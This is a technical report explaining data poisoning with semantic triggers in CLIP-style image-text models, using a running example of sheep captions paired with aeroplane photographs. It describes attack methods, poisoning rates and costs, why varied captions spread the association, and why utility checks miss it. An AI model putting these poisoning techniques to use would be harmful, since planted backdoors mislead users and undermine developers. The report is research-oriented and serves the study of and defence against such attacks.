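# Semantic triggers in data poisoning of CLIP-style image-text models

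## Contrastive pretraining, poisoned captions, and triggers that are meanings

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar numerical descriptions. It is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. These models are used to classify photographs, search for images and process text in several image generators. They learn from image-caption pairs gathered from the web. CLIP used 400 million pairs, too many for people to check individually, so an attacker who adds pairs to such a collection can try to teach the model a false association.

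Security researchers call this data poisoning. Much of the work on it ties the false association to something exact, such as a small square of pixels in a picture or a rare word in a query. An attacker can also tie the association to a meaning, which is then called a semantic trigger. Suppose someone adds photographs of aeroplanes to the training data, with captions about sheep worded in many different ways. If the attack works, a person who later searches for lambs on a hillside gets aeroplanes, even though the query is ordinary. A filter cannot catch this trigger by looking for one string, and a tester who tries only the word "sheep" cannot tell whether the model has linked aeroplanes to the word or to the idea.

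### Training on pairs

Each of the two networks is an encoder, which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. To compare a picture with a sentence, the model takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity.

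*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP. CLIP's designers first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow to train, so they switched to an easier task. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, the model must match each caption to its image. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false pairs.

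Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a positive number called the temperature. The loss, which training tries to make small, has two halves:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

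$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}})$$

This is called the symmetric contrastive loss, or InfoNCE. Each fraction in the first half is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for an image, out of all the captions in the batch, and each fraction in the second half is the probability that it assigns to the right image for a caption. A low temperature exaggerates small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues let the model learn the temperature, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so at each step the model compared every image with its right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

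A batch of three shows the arithmetic. The similarities below are invented, and the temperature is 0.1.

| | "Two lambs graze on grass" | "A jet on a runway" | "A puppy on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of sheep | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photo of an aeroplane | 0.05 | **0.30** | 0.10 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.30** |

In the top row, dividing by the temperature gives 3, 1 and 2, whose exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption's probability is 20.1 / 30.2, or 0.67, so the loss for this row is −log 0.67, or 0.41. The other two rows have losses of 0.20 and 0.41, and the average of the three, 0.34, is the image half of the loss. The same calculation on the columns gives almost the same figure for the text half.

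If a second photograph of an aeroplane replaces the sheep photograph and the caption about lambs stays, the top row becomes 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, because the model represents the new picture like any other aeroplane. This example, which the report uses throughout, comes from *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022). The probability of the lambs caption falls to 0.07, and the row's loss rises to 2.70. To reduce the loss, a training step pulls the aeroplane photograph towards the lambs caption with a relative strength of 0.93. It also pushes the photograph away from the jet caption with a strength of 0.82, since that caption belongs to a different picture in this batch.

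The contrastive loss does not depend on whether a caption is true. The model's only evidence is the pairing itself, and a false pair produces a larger correction than a true one because it contradicts what the model has learned so far. One false pair in a batch of thousands changes the model little, but the pair reappears in every pass through the data, and CLIP was trained for 32 passes.

### Classification and search

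The trained model can sort images into categories for which it was given no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a sheep." and "A photo of an aeroplane." The text encoder embeds the sentences, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model picks the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The same temperature-scaled formula used in training converts the similarities into probabilities over the categories.

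CLIP's accuracy depends partly on how labels are worded. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by adding "A photo of a ..." before the bare label, and another 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences per category. They also found that some labels were ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. A test for a semantic trigger therefore has to account for different wordings of the same meaning and for words with more than one meaning.

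Text-to-image retrieval, or search, uses the same two encoders. The user types a description, and the system ranks every image in its gallery by cosine similarity to it. Yang and colleagues chose this task for their attacks because the query is free text, which properly tests the text encoder. The reverse task, finding the caption for a given image, is called text retrieval.

### Poisoning, backdoors and two kinds of trigger

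In the terms of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, data poisoning covers any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A backdoor is a narrower thing: a learned behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger and stays away otherwise. In *Phantasia* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that generate text about images, the standard definition takes two lines:

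$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(G(x)) = y^{*}$$

Here $f$ is the poisoned model, $x$ an ordinary input, $y$ the correct output and $y^{*}$ the output the attacker wants. The function $G$ inserts the trigger, for instance a patch of pixels or an odd token. This kind of trigger is called fixed because it is one exact word, phrase or image pattern. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test fixed triggers in text by appending a chosen word or sentence to the input.

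The sheep example has no $G$. Yang and colleagues state in an appendix that they set no fixed trigger word and relied on expressions with similar meaning. They query the poisoned model with "A white sheep and a black sheep in a field." and with "Two lambs, one white and one black, graze on grass.", which does not contain the word "sheep". From here on, we call sheep the source meaning and the aeroplane images the target. The target may be one particular photograph or any member of the class. A model has learned the semantic trigger if texts that express the source meaning retrieve the target, even when their wording is absent from the poisoned captions, while results for other texts stay the same.

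A semantic trigger doesn't fit neatly into NIST's scheme. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack that requires control of both the training data and the test data, because someone has to insert the pattern into the input when the model is used. With a semantic trigger, an ordinary user who wants a picture of sheep supplies the trigger, without any further involvement from the attacker. NIST's other category, targeted poisoning, requires control of only the training data, but it concerns a few chosen test inputs, and there is no fixed number of ways to describe sheep. Yang and colleagues call their attacks poisoning and don't use the word backdoor. The broader definition of a backdoor, as behaviour tied to any kind of trigger, covers both inserted patterns and semantic triggers.

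A fixed trigger made of a rare token may never occur in normal testing, so the model can pass every ordinary check. Ordinary queries can activate a semantic trigger, so if the trigger is sheep, anyone who searches for sheep will notice. But the model has learned thousands of concepts, and a tester who doesn't know which one is the trigger may not think to search for sheep.

### Other things called a "semantic trigger"

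The term "semantic trigger" also refers to quite different attacks. *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for short strings of tokens, two to four in the main tests, that look like nonsense to a person. Inserting one into a prompt pushes the generated image towards a preset theme, such as snow or an oil painting. Here "semantic" describes the effect, since the trigger itself has no meaning. The attack also involves no data poisoning, because the strings exploit a text encoder as released.

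Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) poison training data in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*. Their trigger is a mismatch between an image and its accompanying text, for example over the colour of an object. In work on image classifiers, "semantic trigger" often means a visible object in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face, rather than a square of pixels pasted over the image. A defence that stops one of these kinds of trigger may not stop the others. Whether a published result applies to captions about sheep depends partly on what the input had to contain and whether anybody had altered the training set.

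### The measures

Most experiments on the subject report one or more of five quantities. The examples in the table use invented numbers, except the last, which follows the main experiment of Yang and colleagues.

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@K | Share of queries for which a target appears among the first K results | 86 of 100 sheep queries show an aeroplane in the first 5 results: Hit@5 = 86 / 100 = 0.86 |
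| MinRank | Best rank of any target image in the results for a query, averaged over queries | Best aeroplane at ranks 1, 2 and 6 for three queries: (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intended | 60 of 80 attacked images land in the wrong class: 60 / 80 = 75% |
| Utility | Performance on the ordinary task, compared with a clean model | Hit@10 of 0.96 against 0.97 for the clean model: a loss of 0.01 |
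| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs divided by all training pairs | 125 / 161,500 = 0.08% |

A high Hit@K and a low MinRank both favour the attacker, but neither means much without a baseline when the target is a whole class. The smaller of the two test galleries used by Yang and colleagues holds 500 images, 25 of them aeroplanes. If the images were ranked at random, at least one aeroplane would appear in the first ten about 40% of the time, while a single target image would appear there 2% of the time. A Hit@10 of 0.5 would thus be a strong result for a single image but a weak one for the aeroplane class. Yang and colleagues used another sensible baseline. They took the same number of randomly chosen captions from the test set and counted how often those retrieved the target.

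A semantic trigger is hard to detect from average utility. If sheep make up one query in a hundred, a model that fails on all of them loses only one percentage point on average, which is within the range that papers describe as preserved utility. An unchanged average is evidence that the poisoning did no general damage, but not that the model is clean.

The denominator of the attack success rate varies between experiments. In some, the rate is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds against one model. When the attack targets one particular image, each trained model gives only one success or failure, so the rate is the share of training runs in which the attack succeeds.

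### How few pairs it takes

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) made the subject urgent. Earlier poisoning research had mostly dealt with curated, hand-labelled datasets, where an attacker must get a bad example past a human reviewer. Carlini and Terzis pointed out that CLIP-style training removes the reviewer by design. They trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a standard network of moderate size) on Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million captioned web images, and on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. Training one model took roughly 100 GPU-hours on Conceptual Captions and 600 on YFCC.

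The first attack paired one chosen image with captions describing a wrong class. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million made the model misclassify that image in 40% of cases. The second attack planted a backdoor by adding a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, less than 1% of the picture's area, to the poisoned images and giving them captions of the target class. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, about 300 pairs, the model classified other images with the patch as the target class half the time. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall significantly.

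To vary the conditions without training thousands of models, they replaced the success rate with a steadier measure of how much more similar the embeddings of two unrelated images are when both carry the patch than when neither does. A fixed number of 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well whether the whole training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, a sixtyfold change in the poisoning rate. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack held up in training sets of up to 1 million pairs but weakened at 2 million. The number of poisoned pairs can therefore matter more than the rate, so a report needs to give the number as well. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million.

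The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) treats this work as the foundation for most of what followed. It explains the effect by saying that poisoning a contrastive model changes the geometry of the embeddings, whereas poisoning an ordinary classifier may only move the boundary between two labels. In both attacks, an image triggered the error. A year after those attacks, Yang and colleagues used text as the trigger instead, and with 125 poisoned pairs got their model to return images of aeroplanes for most queries about sheep.

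### What the attacker can and cannot do

All these experiments assume that the bad pairs are already in the dataset. Whether an outsider could put them there was an open question until Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many such datasets are lists of links, and there was no guarantee that a link still led to the image the curators had seen. At 2023 prices, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections of image-caption pairs, for about $60. Without altering any public dataset, the team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and the model trained on that copy misclassified the chosen image in 60% of trials.

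They also checked Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that anyone had actually done this, and found none. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, once notified, added the recommended integrity checks, which let a downloader confirm that a file has not changed. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still lacked these checks.

The attacker in that study could change images but not captions, whereas Carlini and Terzis had let theirs change both. The restriction offers little protection against a semantic trigger, because putting a substituted photograph with a genuine caption about lambs creates the same false pair as putting a forged caption with a genuine photograph.

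Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions about the attacker, and the rest of this report adopts them. The attacker can publish a small number of image-caption pairs (1 to 10,000, according to Yao and colleagues) where a collector may pick them up. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or settings and does not control its training. The attacker also does not control the collection or the filters, so some or all of the poisoned pairs may never reach the model. A published poisoning rate counts only the pairs the model trained on, so if a filter removes nine in ten, the attacker has to publish ten times as many to reach that rate.

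Some poisoning rates in the literature are hard to reconcile with these assumptions. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.08% of a small dataset used to fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model. The same share of CLIP's 400 million pretraining pairs would be 320,000, far more than the 10,000 that Yao and colleagues allow. A few hundred pairs might still be enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share, as it did for the pixel patch. But that result is only weak evidence about semantic triggers, because a meaning, unlike a patch, can look different from one image to the next.

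## How a poisoned caption affects wordings the model never saw

A training step changes an encoder's weights, and the encoder uses the same weights for every caption. Pulling "Two lambs graze on grass" towards a photograph of an aeroplane therefore also moves other captions, including ones that aren't in the training data. How far each one moves depends on what it has in common with the poisoned caption.

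### The simplest case

Suppose the text encoder is linear. It turns a caption $c$ into a list of features $\phi(c)$, scaled to length one, and multiplies them by a matrix of weights $W$ to get the embedding. Let $v$ be the embedding of the aeroplane photograph, also of length one and for the moment fixed. If we ignore the rescaling that a real model applies to its text embeddings, the similarity between photograph and caption is

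$$s(c) = v^{\top} W \phi(c)$$

To raise this similarity for a poisoned caption $a$, training adds a multiple of the gradient of $s(a)$, which is $v\,\phi(a)^{\top}$, to the weights. The step size $\eta$ combines the learning rate with the strength of the pull:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta\, v\,\phi(a)^{\top}$$

Now apply the new weights to a different caption $b$:

$$W_{\text{new}}\,\phi(b) - W\phi(b) = \eta\,\big(\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)\big)\,v$$

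The embedding of $b$ moves towards the aeroplane photograph by the step size times the overlap between the two captions' features. The arithmetic below uses invented overlaps and a step size of 0.1.

| Caption | Overlap with the poisoned caption | Rise in similarity to the aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| "Two lambs graze on grass" (poisoned) | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "A pair of young sheep feeding in a meadow" | 0.9 | 0.09 |
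| "A bowl of soup on a table" | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The paraphrase gets nine tenths of the effect even though the model never trained on it. The soup caption also moves a little. That drift would add up over many steps, but correctly captioned photographs of soup counteract it.

How much poisoning one caption affects another depends on the features. If the features recorded only which words a caption contains, the first two captions in the table, which share no words, would have an overlap of zero, and poisoning one would not affect the other. An overlap of 0.9 requires an encoder that already represents lambs and young sheep in much the same way.

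### What changes in a deep encoder

CLIP's text encoder has many layers, and its features change as it trains. For one small step the same rule still holds approximately, with gradients in place of features. If $\theta$ stands for all the encoder's weights, then

$$\Delta s(b) \approx \eta\;\nabla_{\theta}s(a)\cdot\nabla_{\theta}s(b)$$

Researchers call this overlap of gradients the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the model's outputs for two captions depend on the same weights in the same way. Shared meaning can cause this, but so can shared words or similar sentence structure. The overlap also changes during training.

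The same step also updates the image encoder, pulling the photograph's embedding towards the embedding of caption $a$. This raises the photograph's similarity to caption $b$ in proportion to the cosine similarity of the two captions' embeddings. Other photographs of aeroplanes shift in the same way to the extent that they resemble the first one. The association can spread through either encoder, and Yang and colleagues found that their attack still worked when they froze one of the two. When it spreads through the image encoder, the similarity between the final text embeddings matters directly, and researchers have measured this similarity.

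### Correct pairs pull the captions back

The training data also contains photographs of sheep with truthful captions. In the linear case, take a new caption that overlaps equally, by $\rho$, with all the sheep captions in the data. If $n_p$ of those are poisoned and $n_c$ are clean, and every pair pulls with the same strength, the new caption's embedding moves by

$$\eta\rho\,(n_p\,v_{\text{aeroplane}} + n_c\,v_{\text{sheep}})$$

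Its direction depends on the ratio of $n_p$ to $n_c$. It does not depend on the number of pairs about unrelated subjects, such as soup or bicycles, although those pairs make up most of the denominator of the poisoning rate.

In practice the pulls are unequal. In the batch of three from the previous section, the false pair pulled with a relative strength of 0.93, nearly three times the correct sheep pair's 0.33. This advantage shrinks as the model learns the false association, and the correct pairs pull harder as the captions move away from the sheep.

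In the main experiment of Yang and colleagues, the 125 poisoned pairs were a tiny share of the whole dataset but about half of the labelled sheep captions. The labelled data held only 25 photographs of sheep with five captions each, which makes 125 clean pairs. The poisoned share among all sheep captions was somewhat lower, since the unlabelled photographs must include some sheep. The attackers also took their poisoned captions from the clean data, so the same sentences appeared with both sheep and aeroplanes. This roughly even split fits the results, in which the highest-ranked aeroplane came second on average and an aeroplane came first for only 28% of sheep queries.

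Another of their experiments also suggests, though only weakly, that the ratio of poisoned to clean captions about the source meaning is what matters. They used boats as the source meaning and cut the COCO dataset of captioned photographs to a half and then a quarter, sampling within each class. Because they kept the poisoning rate at 0.24%, the ratio stayed roughly constant while the number of poisoned pairs fell from 1,420 to about 355. The attack's success showed no relation to the size of the dataset, but this is weak evidence because 355 pairs may have been enough. A direct test would change the number of clean pairs for the source meaning while holding the poisoned pairs fixed, and none of their experiments does this.

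Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked equally well in datasets of very different sizes. Dilution also gives a reason to doubt that this result carries over to semantic triggers. Their trigger was a patch of pixels that no clean image contained, so a bigger dataset added no pairs that contradicted it, whereas a bigger dataset does add clean pairs about sheep. If one caption in 20,000 described sheep (an invented figure), CLIP's 400 million pairs would include 20,000 clean sheep pairs. To match them one for one, an attacker would need twice the 10,000 poisoned pairs that Yao and colleagues allow. For a concept with only a hundred clean pairs, the attacker would need only a hundred. Clean pairs also dilute the attack when the target images show something common, which is how Yang and colleagues explain their poor results when the target was "person".

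### Why varied wording can strengthen the association

An attacker could repeat one caption 25 times or write 25 different ones. The formula for the linear encoder shows why the second choice spreads further. Suppose that any two sheep captions have an overlap of $\rho$, and that training takes one equal step on each of $n$ different captions. Each trained caption receives its own step plus a fraction $\rho$ of the other $n-1$. A new caption about sheep receives a fraction $\rho$ of all $n$. The new caption's shift, as a share of the shift in a trained one, is therefore

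$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With an overlap of 0.5 between wordings, the model responds to an unseen wording 0.5 times as strongly as to a trained one after training on a single caption, 0.8 times after four and 0.96 times after 25. Repeating the single caption never raises the figure above 0.5, because the corrections fade once the model fits that caption. With 25 wordings, the peculiarities of each sentence point in different directions and contribute little, while what the sentences have in common accumulates. If the attacker has varied the wording well, what they have in common is their meaning.

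When every caption contains the word "sheep", the word's effect accumulates too. If half of the 0.5 overlap comes from the shared word and half from the meaning, a caption about lambs that avoids the word overlaps by only 0.25 with each poisoned caption. With 25 poisoned captions, it shifts 0.48 times as far as a trained caption, and adding more captions of the same kind never raises this ratio above 0.5. A caption about the black sheep of the family, which contains the word but isn't about the animal, would shift just as far. Nobody could tell from either result alone whether the model had learned the word or the meaning.

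Clean data can make the model even more likely to rely on a word shared by the poisoned captions. If half of all sheep captions are paired with sheep and half with aeroplanes, the meaning predicts an aeroplane only half the time. A phrase that occurs in every poisoned caption and no clean one, such as an unusual adjective, a fixed opening, or a stylistic habit of the person or program that wrote the captions, predicts it every time. The model can then learn that phrase as a fixed trigger by accident, even though the captions look varied to a reader. Yang and colleagues reused genuine captions that also appeared with the right photographs, so their poisoned text contained no such phrase. However, their experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the word "sheep" itself.

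### How stable CLIP's text embeddings are

All of this assumes that captions with the same meaning overlap strongly, which is only partly true for CLIP. In *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) searched a collection of COCO photographs with 4,155 queries and then with a paraphrase of each, written by a language model and checked by people. For OpenAI's original CLIP, the average overlap between the two lists of ten results was 67.2%. For example, "A newly married couple walking down a street" and "A recently wed couple strolling down a road" returned noticeably different pictures.

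How much the search results change depends on the kind of rewording. *PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber et al., 2025) tested rewordings of captions such as "A photo of a young female academic". Replacing "an image of" with "a picture of" kept 89% of the first 100 results. Using synonyms for the descriptive words kept between 63% and 74%, and free rewriting by a language model kept about 64%. Some of that loss is legitimate, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. The paper also reports almost no correlation between the full rankings. That is hard to reconcile with more than 70% agreement in the first 1,000 results, so the overlap figures are safer to rely on.

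The results look worse in a larger gallery. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 queries against about a million video frames with seven models. Their instability measure runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common, and gives extra weight to the top results. Its baseline across the models was 0.568, and synonyms and paraphrases were among the most disruptive edits. A gallery of that size probably contains many frames that match a query about equally well, so a small change in the text embedding is enough to reorder them.

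For a semantic trigger, such overlap figures make CLIP look less stable than it is. Two searches for sheep can score zero on overlap because they return different photographs, even if every photograph shows sheep. An attack aimed at the whole class of aeroplanes succeeds if any aeroplane ranks high, so the new wording only needs to land in the right region of the embedding space. A more relevant test is whether a paraphrase lies closer to the original caption than a caption about something else does.

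*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether text encoders group captions by meaning, using 4,757 sets of three captions. Two captions in each set mean the same thing in different words, and the third is a near-copy of one of them with a changed meaning. The text encoder passes if it places the two equivalent captions closer to each other than either is to the near-copy. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time, and people scored between 93% and 98%. The table compares the original CLIP with a later model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, whose text encoder started from RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text.

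| Change in the near-copy | Original CLIP | Model started from RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| One object replaced by another | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| An attribute replaced | 59.1% | 80.5% |
| A relation replaced | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| Two attributes swapped | 33.0% | 52.7% |
| Two objects swapped | 19.7% | 29.4% |

The result in the top row, which applies to the sheep example, helps the attacker. CLIP usually puts two descriptions of the same objects closer together than two similar sentences about different objects. In about one case in six it doesn't, so a poisoned caption about lambs grazing on grass may affect a query about cows grazing on grass as much as it affects a reworded query about lambs. The lower rows suggest that a trigger based on who does what to whom would be hard to separate from the same scene with the roles reversed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* found the same weakness in a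 CLIP model the same size as the one Yang and colleagues attacked.

That 2026 paper compared the encoder's final internal states for 1,491 captions before and after changing a relation, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.992. The average was 0.943 for 2,400 captions in which a colour was changed.

A poisoned caption has less effect on unusual names for an object. *SynCLIP* (2026) tested object detectors built on CLIP by replacing category names with synonyms, such as "striped horse" for "zebra". On categories the detectors weren't trained on, average precision fell from 37.6 to 28.8 for one detector and from 41.0 to 31.5 for another. The test covered detection rather than search, and some of the synonyms are obscure ("hippotigris"). Still, the results suggest that a trigger learned from ordinary captions about sheep would work more reliably with "lamb" than with a zoological name.

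Developers are working to remove this instability. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder to place captions near their paraphrases, which raised the average overlap from 67.2% to 72.2%. *SemCLIP* adds a transform that brings synonymous nouns and their images closer together. By the derivation above, an encoder that treats paraphrases more alike should also spread a poisoned association to more wordings, but neither project tested this on a poisoned model.

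### Fine-tuning and pretraining

The CLIP model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned in pretraining that lambs and sheep look alike, so the poisoned pairs only had to link aeroplanes to an existing group of captions. That would explain why the attack worked after one or two passes through the data. The attack also worked when the team poisoned captions from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of image regions, and tested with full sentences from another dataset. An aeroplane appeared in the first five results for 88% of sheep queries. Because the team had selected the sheep captions by searching for "sheep", "lamb" or "goat", this result is better evidence that the association carried over to new sentences than that it carried over to new nouns.

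A model trained from scratch has no such group at the start. "Lamb" and "sheep" are two unrelated entries in its vocabulary, and the model learns to group them because both occur with photographs of the same animals and in similar sentences. It learns this mostly from clean pairs, which also dilute the attack. A common concept has many clean pairs, so its words are well grouped but the attack is heavily diluted. The attack is diluted less when the concept is rare, but the group may never form properly. Poisoned captions can also contribute a little to the grouping, since pairing both words with images of aeroplanes draws the words together.

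The effect of a poisoned caption also depends on when the model sees it. In the first passes through the data, a poisoned caption about lambs may teach the model little beyond the word "lambs". Once the model has learned to group descriptions of sheep together, the same caption affects other descriptions in the group, and this could happen many times over CLIP's 32 passes. Pretraining from scratch therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a semantic trigger, but success in fine-tuning doesn't show that the same number of poisoned pairs would work in pretraining.

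How well a pretrained model groups paraphrases depends on its data and its starting point. In tests by Kim and colleagues, average overlap was 67.6% for a model trained on 400 million public pairs and 70.6% for one trained on 2 billion. It rose to 72.5% when the text encoder also started from RoBERTa, and so already had some knowledge of which words are related. A small model trained from scratch on a few million pairs and poisoned to link sheep with aeroplanes may fail to return aeroplanes for "lamb" only because it never learned that a lamb is a young sheep. If a clean copy of the model doesn't retrieve sheep for "lamb" either, the failed attack is little evidence about larger models.

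## Setting up a test: source meaning, target images and number of poisoned pairs

In a controlled test of a semantic trigger, the experimenter picks a source meaning, a target and a number of poisoned pairs, then trains two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those pairs. The experimenter then searches with both models, using captions that neither has seen. Yang and colleagues roughly followed this method and varied most of the choices, so their paper gives some idea of which ones matter.

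### Three versions of the attack

In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the source meaning is the class label "sheep" from PASCAL, a set of 1,000 photographs in 20 classes with five human-written captions each. The poisoned captions are those of the sheep photographs. Yang and colleagues "do not specify a fixed word trigger", so the wording varies from caption to caption. The caption about a white sheep and a black sheep counts as a sheep caption, and so does the one about two lambs. The published scores don't separate queries that contain the word "sheep" from queries that avoid it.

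The team defined three attacks. Attack I ties the captions of a class $A$ to one image $x^{*}$, and Attack II ties them to a whole class $B$ of images. If $T_A$ stands for training captions of class $A$ and $X_B$ for training images of class $B$, the poisoned pairs take these forms:

$$\text{Attack I: } \{(t, x^{*}) : t \in T_A\} \qquad \text{Attack II: } \{(t, x) : t \in T_A,\; x \in X_B\}$$

Attack III plants several associations of the second kind in one round of poisoning, for instance sheep with aeroplanes and sofas with birds.

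Attack I tests only whether the association generalises to new captions, because the tester looks for the same photograph the model trained on. In Attack II, the aeroplane images in the gallery are also new to the model, but any aeroplane counts as a hit, so the scores of the two attacks are not directly comparable.

### Model and data

The team started from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image encoder, a transformer that splits each image into squares 32 pixels wide. They fine-tuned it for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128 pairs.

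Because PASCAL alone is too small, the researchers combined half of it with Flickr30k, which has about 159,000 captions for some 32,000 photographs and no class labels. They added 125 poisoned pairs, or 0.08%, to the combined set, called Flickr-PASCAL. At that rate, about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. The other half of PASCAL supplied the gallery of 500 photographs and the 125 sheep captions used as queries.

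On COCO the source was boats and the target was dogs, with 1,420 poisoned pairs, or about 0.24%. The gallery held 3,900 photographs, 50 from each of 78 classes, which gives 250 boat queries. COCO's labels suit the experiment less well because its photographs often show several things, and the team labelled each photograph with one of its objects, chosen at random. A photograph of a harbour café could count as a boat photograph even if none of its captions mention the boat in the background. The team examined a sample of the labels and found them reasonable, but a loose label still makes both the source meaning and the target less precise.

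### Results against a baseline

Each cell in the table gives the baseline score, for randomly chosen captions, followed by the poisoned model's score for captions of the source class.

| Association | Dataset | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack I** | | | | | |
| Sheep to one aeroplane photo | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.000 → 0.320 | 0.032 → 0.928 | 0.032 → 0.968 | 79.2 → 2.2 |
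| Boats to one dog photo | COCO | 0.000 → 0.016 | 0.020 → 0.472 | 0.036 → 0.784 | 153.9 → 12.7 |
| **Attack II** | | | | | |
| Sheep to aeroplanes | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.024 → 0.280 | 0.088 → 0.864 | 0.200 → 0.936 | 51.0 → 2.2 |
| Boats to dogs | COCO | 0.024 → 0.012 | 0.072 → 0.212 | 0.116 → 0.516 | 123.1 → 15.3 |
| **Attack III** | | | | | |
| Sheep to aeroplanes | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.048 → 0.352 | 0.120 → 0.864 | 0.216 → 0.976 | 46.6 → 2.2 |
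| Sofas to birds | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.048 → 0.008 | 0.152 → 0.248 | 0.208 → 0.552 | 33.9 → 12.8 |
| Boats to dogs | COCO | 0.020 → 0.016 | 0.060 → 0.272 | 0.120 → 0.604 | 125.4 → 13.9 |
| Zebras to trains | COCO | 0.012 → 0.012 | 0.020 → 0.180 | 0.032 → 0.516 | 288.5 → 12.8 |

On Flickr-PASCAL, sheep captions retrieved the chosen aeroplane photograph in the top five results 93% of the time. When the target was the whole aeroplane class, an aeroplane image appeared in the top ten for 117 of the 125 queries but ranked first for only 35.

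The attack was weaker on COCO and did not put dogs in first place more often. A dog ranked first for 3 of the 250 boat queries, compared with 6 of the 250 random captions. The truthful boat pairs probably kept a better match in first place while the dogs moved up below it. Some of the gap between the datasets is due to gallery size, since rank 15 out of 3,900 and rank 2.2 out of 500 are both in about the top 0.4%.

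Planting a second association did not weaken the first, as 98% of sheep queries still returned an aeroplane in the first ten results. The second association was much weaker, with only one of 125 sofa queries returning a bird in first place. The choice of concepts evidently matters a great deal.

Random captions are a debatable baseline because about one PASCAL caption in twenty describes an aeroplane and should retrieve aeroplane images. In the same paper, the team also ran the sheep queries on the pretrained model without fine-tuning, which gives a better comparison. An aeroplane appeared in the first ten results for 3.2% of those queries, compared with 20% for the random captions, so the published baseline understates the attack's effect. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned pairs would be an even better control.

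The single target photograph, of a dog, ranked oddly high at baseline. Its average rank was 154 out of 3,900, for captions that mostly had nothing to do with dogs, whereas random ordering would give an average of about 1,950. The photograph may rank high for all sorts of queries, though the paper doesn't discuss this. A tester who uses a single target image should repeat the test with several others, in case the first ranks high regardless of the query.

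Most of these figures also come from one training run. When Yang and colleagues repeated Attack II on Flickr-PASCAL five times, Hit@1 averaged 0.208 with a standard deviation of 0.065, so the 0.280 in the table is about one standard deviation above that average. Hit@10 was steadier, averaging 0.958 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The top two matches often have similar scores, and a small change in training can reverse their order.

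### Ordinary search after poisoning

Poisoning barely changed the model's utility. On Flickr-PASCAL, the clean model ranked the right image for a caption in its top ten 97.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% after Attack II and 95.4% after Attack III. On COCO, the rate rose from 83.6% for the clean model to 86.6% after Attack II. False captions are unlikely to have improved the model, so the three-point difference may only reflect variation between training runs. If so, real damage of the same size could go unnoticed.

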